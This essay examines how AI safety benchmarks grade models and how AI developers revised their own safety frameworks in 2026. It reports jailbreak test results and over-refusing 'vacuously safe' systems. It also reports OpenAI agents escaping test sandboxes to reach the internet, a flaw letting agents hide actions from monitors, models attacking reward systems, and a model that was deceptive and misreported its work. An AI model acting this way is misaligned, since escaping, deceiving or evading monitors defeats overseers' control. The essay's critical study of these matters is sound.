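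MLCommons expects the reference to improve and wants the grades to become stricter as it does. This keeps the standard from relying on a fixed allowance, which can stay in force after the evidence for it has changed, as the European margin for portable emissions instruments did. But buyers have to know which version of the test produced a grade, so MLCommons requires companies that publish a result to state the version and to declare results from withdrawn versions obsolete.

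### When the reference is weak

A limit set relative to a reference rate of violating answers is lenient when that rate is high. In a draft Chinese-language test, MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, the cut-offs for indiscriminate weapons imply a reference rate of about 60 percent. A model could give violating answers to 89 percent of those prompts and still earn Good. Under the grading formula, a model that violated the guidelines every time would score 1.7 times the reference and earn Fair, so no model could earn Poor. For child sexual exploitation, a violation rate of up to 22.8 percent counted as Very Good.

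These cut-offs come from a practice version, and the true violation rates were probably lower because the AI jury tends to overcount violations. Even so, the benchmark already has an absolute limit for its best grade, and MLCommons could also set one for the worst, a rate above which a model earns Poor however badly the reference does.

MLCommons also defends relative grades by arguing that the jury's mistakes affect both the reference and the model, which reduces their effect on the grade. This is only partly right, because false alarms push every ratio towards 1. Suppose the reference violates the guidelines in 10 percent of its answers and a much safer model does so in 2 percent. The true ratio is 0.2, which is Very Good. If the jury catches every violation but also flags a tenth of the acceptable answers, the measured rates are 19 and 11.8 percent. The ratio rises to 0.62, and the safer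 model's grade drops to Good. The same mistakes improve the grade of a dangerous model with a true rate of 35 percent from Poor to Fair, because its ratio falls from 3.5 to 2.2.

### Thirty-nine systems under attack

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* compares how 39 systems responded to plainly harmful prompts and to jailbreaks. Three systems earned Very Good on the plain prompts, and none earned Excellent. No system did better than Good on the jailbreaks. Grades were lower on the jailbreaks than on the plain prompts for 35 systems, by one step for 29 and by two for six.

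Whether every system failed depends on the grade required. None of the 39 systems earned Excellent, but some could reach Good, partly because that grade was lenient. The published cut-offs imply a reference rate of 15.4 percent, so a system could give violating answers to 23 percent of the prompts and still earn Good.

MLCommons withheld the systems' names, so buyers could not use the results and developers faced no public pressure. It also warned that the jury's error rates were "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

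In October 2026, Maple, Yucel and colleagues published the next version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, in which they name the systems, explain how they chose them and report the jury's error rates. They tested eight open models on 264 harmful prompts, first unchanged and then as jailbreaks. The average share of violating answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent, an increase of 7.57 percentage points, compared with an increase of 19.8 points in version 0.5.

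Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as an improvement in safety, because the models, prompts, attacks and jury had all changed. The mix of models alone could account for much of the difference. The three small models became worse by about 21 points on average, close to the earlier figure. The five large ones must have averaged about zero for the overall average to be 7.57. With six models like the small ones and two like the large ones, the average would have worsened by nearly 16 points on the same test.

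Three of the large models gave fewer violating answers when attacked than when not attacked. They may have recognised the attacks and refused, failed to understand the altered prompts, or given harmful answers in a form the jury didn't recognise. Only the first would make them safer in any useful sense, and the results do not show which explanation is correct.

MLCommons also chose the prompts in a way that made some failures likely. It tested a larger pool on 12 models and kept only the prompts that drew an unsafe answer from at least two of them. This was a sensible way to build a short test, because a prompt that every model handles safely doesn't help distinguish between models. But the resulting rates don't measure the share of all harmful requests that a model would answer.

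### Two models that held

In a smaller study in July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, tested four leading models on requests for help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. It made 1,500 attacks on each model and looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area of risk. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

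Failing to find a jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. FAR.AI assembled 1,000 of its attacks at random. If none of 1,000 such attacks succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 0.3 percent, but that figure doesn't cover other kinds of attack or attackers with more time.

Given this result, FAR.AI based its Minimal Standard for Safeguards entirely on defences that other leading developers already use, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes. A company that fails the standard cannot easily argue that it is beyond current technology, because competitors meet it. NHTSA made a similar argument when it pointed to one inexpensive car that could pass its braking test. FAR.AI calls the standard a floor and says that meeting it doesn't make a model secure.

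The success of two models weakens the argument that safety requirements should be relaxed because "everyone fails". But the number of jailbreaks measures only harm, and does not show how many legitimate questions from chemists or network engineers the two models also refuse.

### The chatbot that always refuses

A chatbot that refuses every request passes every test for harmful answers, just as a PMU that always reports a ROCOF of zero passes any test in which the frequency is constant. MLCommons acknowledges in its FAQ that AILuminate does not test usefulness, so a useless system could do well, though MLCommons expects such systems to be rare. Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores together with capability scores, because a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe".

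The top grade may favour such a system. In the main AILuminate test, Excellent allows 12 violating answers out of 12,000. In the jailbreak benchmark, it allows none on the 264 unchanged prompts, since a single violation is 0.38 percent. At that level, the jury's mistakes affect the grade more than the model's do. If the jury wrongly flagged two in every thousand acceptable answers, a chatbot that gave no violating answers would miss Excellent.

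When Maple and colleagues compared the jury in the jailbreak benchmark with human judgements, it missed 16.4 percent of the violating answers and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of the acceptable ones. These rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because even a perfectly safe model would then have had 37.9 percent of its answers flagged, twice the average for real models under attack. The jury must therefore raise fewer false alarms on the answers that models usually give. It first looks for a refusal and counts a clear one as safe without further analysis. A careful, helpful answer to a delicate question goes through the later steps, where the jury has more chances to make an error.

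The threshold for an "Excellent" rating has the same fault as the old ROCOF limit of 0.01 hertz per second. It is smaller than the measurement noise, and the easiest way to meet it is to give no answer.

The usual remedy is to add an over-refusal test, which measures how often a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. A chatbot that refuses everything has an error rate of zero on the harm test and 100 percent on the over-refusal test, while one that answers everything has the reverse. Separate limits on the two rates would exclude both chatbots, just as UL's fire and hamburger tests together exclude smoke alarms that never sound or always sound. Averaging the rates would be a mistake, because a model could then offset dangerous answers by answering more of the harmless questions.

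MLCommons forbids developers from studying its hazard categories and training a model to refuse those topics selectively, and it can exclude or permanently ban systems that break its rules. This deters deliberate cheating, but it doesn't address models that give safe answers by accident. When MLCommons tried out a test with pictures, some open models seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the question.

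### The agent that does nothing

Tests of AI agents have a similar problem. τ-bench checks whether an agent has left the company's database in the correct state and, for some tasks, whether its reply contains a required piece of text. In one task, a customer asks for a refund on a nonrefundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and decline, which leaves the database unchanged, but the database would also be unchanged if the agent never read the request.

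*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately passes 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail ones. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) rechecked the retail tasks and found that an empty run still passed 5 of the 115, or 4.3 percent. Six percent would be seven tasks, so the counts differ slightly, perhaps because the papers used different versions of the benchmark.

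The do-nothing agent looks even better on τ-bench's measure of reliability, which is the chance that an agent completes the same task on all of several attempts. An agent that completes each task 80 percent of the time has only a 17 percent chance of completing it eight times in a row. The do-nothing agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task, so it still passes 38 percent of the airline tasks on all eight attempts. Yao and colleagues found that the best agents of 2024 scored below 25 percent on the retail tasks by this measure.

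Many of the affected tasks test safety by checking whether an agent obeys a rule against doing something. The designers could require evidence that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it was declining. They could also publish the do-nothing score beside every result, so readers know that an airline score of 50 percent is only 12 points higher than an agent would get by doing nothing.

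The 2026 recheck also shows how to test a scoring program without running a model. It replayed a recorded success, which the program scored as a pass. It then corrupted one database entry in the recording and, in another case, replaced the required answer with a wrong one. The program correctly failed both. The scoring therefore worked when a task required the agent to do something, and the fault was in tasks that required no action.

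### Correct answers marked wrong

Errors in a test can also make models look worse than they are. SWE-bench Verified is a capability benchmark in which a model repairs real software and automated tests check the repair. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the benchmark. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4 percent of the audited problems, about 82 problems or 16 percent of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct repairs.

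OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. A model that produces its own correct repair may fail a faulty test, while one that has memorized the official repair will pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memorization.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found errors in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes corrections to 42 percent of the benchmark's problems, which left the hardest tier with 43 problems instead of 50. The best score on that tier was about 5 percent at its launch in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected version in September 2026. If errors were about as common in the hardest tier as elsewhere, correcting them cannot explain most of that rise, because more than half of the tier's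 problems were sound from the start and the early models failed nearly all of them.

OpenAI examined problems that models had failed, so its audit was suited to finding tests that were too strict. It could easily miss tests that were too lenient, because a test that accepts a faulty repair produces a pass, which nobody investigates. The PMU laboratories could miss the same kind of error. In a safety benchmark, excessive leniency is more dangerous than excessive strictness because the overlooked error is a harmful answer that the jury accepted.

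Safety benchmarks have had less of this kind of scrutiny. MLCommons worked with the UL Research Institutes on a method for rating the reliability of benchmarks, and the AILuminate paper lists ways the benchmark could mislead, with the precautions that MLCommons did and did not take. Maple and colleagues cite a similar project, BenchRisk, which found that most public benchmarks do not stay reliable for long. These reviews examine how people built and ran a benchmark but, unlike OpenAI, don't check its verdicts one by one.

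An outsider could not check AILuminate's verdicts, because MLCommons keeps the official prompts, the jury and the failed answers confidential. Publishing them would let developers train models on the test, which helped spoil SWE-bench Verified. Maple and colleagues say authorised auditors may inspect the full records, and one member organisation has reviewed part of the jailbreak test. An auditor with no stake in the results could go further and check a random sample of answers, including ones the jury accepted, then publish how many verdicts were wrong.

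The human judgements need checking as well. Nine people judged the same 40 answers in the jailbreak benchmark and agreed closely on which were unsafe, with a reliability score of 0.88. Each of the remaining 819 or so answers had only one judge, so it is unknown how many of those labels a second judge would have disputed.

### One model, two scores

The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can matter as much as the model. It presents the task, keeps track of what has happened so far and carries out the model's actions. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's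 working memory.

Both scores are valid. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the foundation treats it that way. The other harness better shows what the model can do with its maker's tools. Utilities faced a similar choice with the PMU whose accuracy depended on whether frequency tracking was on. For a test of dangerous abilities, the higher score matters more, because someone who wants to misuse a model will choose the harness that works best.

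Smaller differences in method also change results. The developer of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, claimed 65 percent on a set of difficult science questions, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55 percent over 16 runs. τ-bench comes with four harnesses. A badly formatted command, such as one with a misplaced bracket, ends the task in one harness but not in another, so an agent could fail a safety requirement in the first because of a formatting error.

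Timing also matters in tests with human attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public contest in which volunteers tried to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late and caution that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it, presumably because the volunteers had already practised on the other models. Its result is therefore not directly comparable with those of models entered earlier.

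### Keeping old models for comparison

A benchmark organisation could use two-way scoring to find out whether AI models are becoming safer or the tests easier. This requires old models that still run. Keeping them should be easier than keeping old PMUs, since a laboratory can copy an open model exactly, but laboratories often rent access from a hosting company instead. Maple and colleagues selected ten models for the jailbreak benchmark but finished testing only eight, because the host soon changed what it offered.

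Models that a company runs on its own servers are harder to preserve. MLCommons counts any change to a chatbot's settings, filters or hidden instructions as a new system, but outsiders may not know when a change has occurred. The developer would have to keep the old version available to testers after withdrawing it from customers, and confirm that the version was unchanged.

Developers also have to preserve the old test, including its jury and its reference model. In the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons also raised the size limit for the small models that supply the reference, from fewer than 15 billion parameters to at most 31 billion. Only three small models completed version 1.0, and the second best of them set the reference. If every model's score stayed the same, a larger pool could only make the reference stricter or leave it unchanged. Grades from the two versions are not comparable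 until someone tests the same models under both.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes a widely used index of model capability, lists 14 retired tests and gives version numbers, so a reader can see that the index includes Terminal-Bench 4.0 and not version 2.1. But a reader can't tell from the version numbers how much harder the new version is. Measuring that requires running some of the old models on it.

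MLCommons could do part of the comparison without running any model again. If it gave the stored answers from version 0.5 to the new jury, any change in the verdicts would be due to the jury alone. Only the comparisons that involve different prompts would need new runs.

MLCommons could publish a table that identifies each prompt only by a code number and lists the jury's verdict on each model's answer. Outsiders could then recalculate every grade with a different reference, or see whether a few prompts caused most of the failures, without seeing the prompts themselves. Developers currently receive only a final report on the official test, whereas NIST gave PMU manufacturers their detailed results.

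The same records would be useful for AI agents. MLCommons (2026) has drafted a scale of maturity levels for agents, in which a higher level is meant to indicate a more reliable system. MLCommons could check this by running the agents that reached one level on the tests for the next.

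## Changing an AI developer's safety requirements when they cannot be met

MLCommons grades models that other companies built, but leading developers mostly use standards they wrote themselves to decide whether to train or release a model. These documents, often called frontier safety frameworks, list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company must have before training or releasing such a model. The same company tests the model, interprets the result and can amend the framework. PMU manufacturers had seats on the committee that wrote their standard, but NIST tested the devices.

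Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some governments, including California's and New York's, have started to require developers to publish them. Developers still largely set their own requirements.

A company that cannot meet its own safety requirement can change the requirement, hold back the model, or stop work until its safeguards improve. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI did all three in 2026. Because each company was judging itself, it matters whether it published its reasons, whether it showed that the requirement was impossible to meet or only burdensome, and whether an outsider checked its judgment.

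### Early changes to Anthropic's policy

Anthropic built its policy on if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 safeguards protect against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

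Anthropic's (2026) record of revisions to its policy lists the requirements the company missed in the policy's first year. Anthropic was supposed to test its models every three months but completed one round three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, saying that the delay had allowed better tests and that a tight schedule would lead to rushed ones. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In that case, Anthropic kept the requirement and began tracking the gaps.

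Anthropic disclosed these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk. But missing a deadline by three days does little to show that the deadline can't be met. The argument about rushed testing is stronger, but it has to be weighed against letting a model's abilities grow for twice as long between tests.

The next change drew more criticism. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote that defines which thieves the ASL-3 security standard does not have to stop. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. The new one excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

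Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before having to meet it. They pointed out that an employee could count as a sophisticated insider by having access to "systems that process model weights". Because Anthropic had not explained this phrase, outsiders could not tell how many employees the standard no longer covered. Anthropic called the revision minor. In its summary, it described what changed but not why, referred readers to a changelog for details, and did not mention any outside review.

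Anthropic was under less pressure than the timing suggests. When it announced the ASL-3 protections, it explained that it was applying them as a precaution, before it was sure that Opus 4 needed them. It could therefore have kept the old footnote and said that it did not yet fully comply.

In 2026, Anthropic cited ASL-3 as evidence that a demanding requirement can be feasible at reasonable cost. That is true of the version with the new footnote, but it is still unknown whether the company could have protected its weights from its own skilled employees.

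### Dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an earlier statement that the system implicitly required Anthropic to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

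One of Anthropic's three reasons was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were also ambiguous. By the time such a trial finishes, more powerful models are available. A PMU reading too close to the limit is ambiguous too, but a better instrument can resolve it.

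Anthropic had two other reasons for the change. It had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. It also feared that the safeguards for higher levels "might prove outright impossible" for one company to implement alone. As an example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND on a level of security meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND considers that level "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will probably take help from national security agencies.

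RAND's judgement is good evidence because it comes from outside Anthropic, but it concerns only one safeguard. Anthropic had left ASL-4 and the levels above it largely undefined, so no one, including Anthropic, could test whether the company was able to comply. The 2011 PMU standard, by contrast, had a reference model that could be tested and that failed.

It is also questionable to call the old commitment unattainable. Anthropic had promised to have the safeguards or to pause, and a company can always pause. It might not have been able to comply and still keep up with its competitors. That is a serious drawback, but the PMU working group's claim about filters was different, because no amount of money would have made them both selective and quick.

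### What Anthropic put in its place

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It deserves credit for this, because a weaker ASL-4 would have required less under the same reassuring name.

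Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry, so readers should at least learn how far the company falls short of its recommendations. IEEE, by contrast, removed two ROCOF limits without asking manufacturers to publish their devices' ROCOF errors.

Anthropic's own targets are now in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and are not binding. Some are easy to meet. One goal was to launch ambitious security research projects, which was entirely within the company's control and which it had done by April. A harder goal was to build an internal method that could find at least as many ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026)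 records that it met this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. The company made the comparison itself, but it preserved the original wording and target date, so readers can see that it didn't quietly change the goal.

Outside review of the Risk Reports is required only in certain circumstances, which did not apply to Anthropic's models in February 2026. In April, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers, though Anthropic still selects them. Such reviews are feasible, since an outside group reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025 and obtained unpublished evidence.

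*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think the change broke the company's commitments, and that some now consider any AI developer's safety commitments worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, defends it by arguing that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The old text even mentioned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The essay concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

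A commenter in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that if the commitment had depended on other companies all along, Anthropic could have said so. This objection is hard to answer. A conditional pledge could have named the competitors that mattered, the safeguards they had to adopt and the person who would decide whether they had. Dropping the pledge in 2026 would then have followed the policy, and outsiders could have checked whether the condition was met.

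### OpenAI stops training

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets capability thresholds. A model reaches Critical, the highest level for cybersecurity, if it can, without human help, either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI also said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the Critical level. The company stopped several kinds of work that summer and autumn:

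| Work that OpenAI stopped | Duration |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. This is risky with a model that can hack, because attacking the system that gives the rewards may be easier than doing the task.

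OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company changed during the first pause. It required stronger isolation for any program that runs model-written code, cut off risky work from the internet, and extended its monitoring to every training run and evaluation in which a sufficiently capable model uses tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring alone uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models, and OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays".

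OpenAI made its requirements stricter after a failure. Its previous monitoring had focused on the work the company considered most dangerous and left out some training runs with tools, much as the 2005 PMU standard had left out changing signals. OpenAI published its reasons and showed that the new requirements were expensive but achievable.

It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In other tests, OpenAI tempted each model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of these tests and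 Astra in none.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not give a pass mark for either test. If Astra had refused 80 percent of the requests, a reader could not have known whether it failed. Other safeguards should catch some of the 8.5 percent that the model let through, and the company alone decided that the model and those safeguards together were enough.

### A second escape and a second pause

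On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an incident cast doubt on the August repairs. A research model in training got past the network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* attributes this to a flaw in how DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, was configured. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

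According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI this time tested its repairs by having teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's configuration that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. After making more repairs, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

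OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the new environments as offline. The day before, the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified this.

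Outsiders found faults that OpenAI had missed, but OpenAI resumed training on its own judgement. NIST handled the PMUs better because it re-tested devices after manufacturers supplied new firmware.

OpenAI has since given outsiders a larger role. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announces that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will examine OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include a secure on-site workplace, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and rules for publication and settling disputes. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company controls models from training to release. IT之家 reports that these controls include a central one that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, a figure the assessors could test directly.

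### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October.

OpenAI's internal tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it described its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

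This requirement was attainable, since GPT-6 Astra had just met it well enough for OpenAI to release that model. The requirement may have been harder to meet for the new model, which OpenAI designed to do more complex work with less supervision, because such work gives a model more chances to exceed its instructions. That added risk is a reason to apply the requirement more carefully rather than relax it.

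Little evidence for the decision has been published. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not name the evaluations. Without the scores, outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short.

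Still, the decision is more convincing than a statement of principle, because OpenAI gave up a major launch the day before its annual developer conference and had little reason to do that for show. But holding back a release mainly protects customers. The model that reached the internet in September was still in training, so no decision about release would have stopped it.

### Europe postpones its own deadline

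Legislators can also find that companies are not ready to meet a requirement. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in machinery, to manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight, among other duties. These requirements were to begin in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

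Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to turn the Act's general duties into detailed specifications by April 2025, but they missed that date. When the European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, it cited both the missing standards and member states' delays in appointing authorities to enforce the rules. The proposal was also part of a wider effort to reduce the burden of regulation on businesses.

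Companies could still comply without the standards. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law, but a company may also demonstrate compliance in another way. Without a standard, it has to interpret phrases such as "appropriate" accuracy itself and risk that a regulator will disagree. The resulting uncertainty and cost fall hardest on small companies.

The detailed test for AI systems did not yet exist, so no system had failed it. The US fire-alarm code postponed its cooking-smoke deadline for the same reason. Outsiders can easily verify this kind of excuse by checking whether the standard has been published. Publication also suggests a natural end to the delay. The Commission had proposed starting the duties a fixed time after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. With fixed dates,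 companies know when to be ready, but the duties will not start earlier if the standards arrive early.

### If competitors don't stop

Anthropic's pledge to pause bound only Anthropic, whereas the EU's duties, once they apply, will bind every company that sells a high-risk system in the EU. The American braking rule also applied to competing carmakers, who could complain about its cost but didn't have to fear that a competitor would be free to ignore it.

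The best argument for dropping a safety requirement that cannot be met is that keeping it would make the most careful developer pause while its competitors continue. The developer's customers and researchers may then move to those competitors. The world would get the same dangerous models from companies with weaker safeguards, and the developer that paused would have less influence over laws and industry practice.

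This argument gets stronger as the pause gets longer. A developer three months ahead of its nearest rival would still lead after a two-month pause, but it would spend the last nine months of a year-long pause behind. Safeguards that no company can build alone could require a pause with no foreseeable end, and Anthropic was right to worry about that. The argument is much weaker against a pause of a few weeks to fix a known fault. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI still released Astra in September.

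The opposing argument is that a safety commitment matters only when the company would prefer to break it. A developer with adequate safeguards doesn't need a rule to keep it from releasing a model without them. If it drops the rule as soon as complying would be expensive, governments and customers who relied on the rule were never protected, and they have less reason to believe the developer's next commitment. Competition is also a poor reason for an exception, because it is always present in this industry and a developer could use it to justify almost any change.

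Companies can sometimes pause without being required to. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called the delay a precaution and said no incident or specific concern had prompted it. Before training starts, Anthropic wants to protect its model weights better and raise its alignment standards, and it is moving dozens of employees to security, monitoring and related work.

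Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic accepted a delay that its competitors had not matched. This counts against the suspicion that it would never again let safety interfere with its plans. But Amodei said the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, so Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory. If it published the security and alignment requirements for the new training run beforehand and let outside reviewers test them, others could tell whether it had met them before the delay ended.
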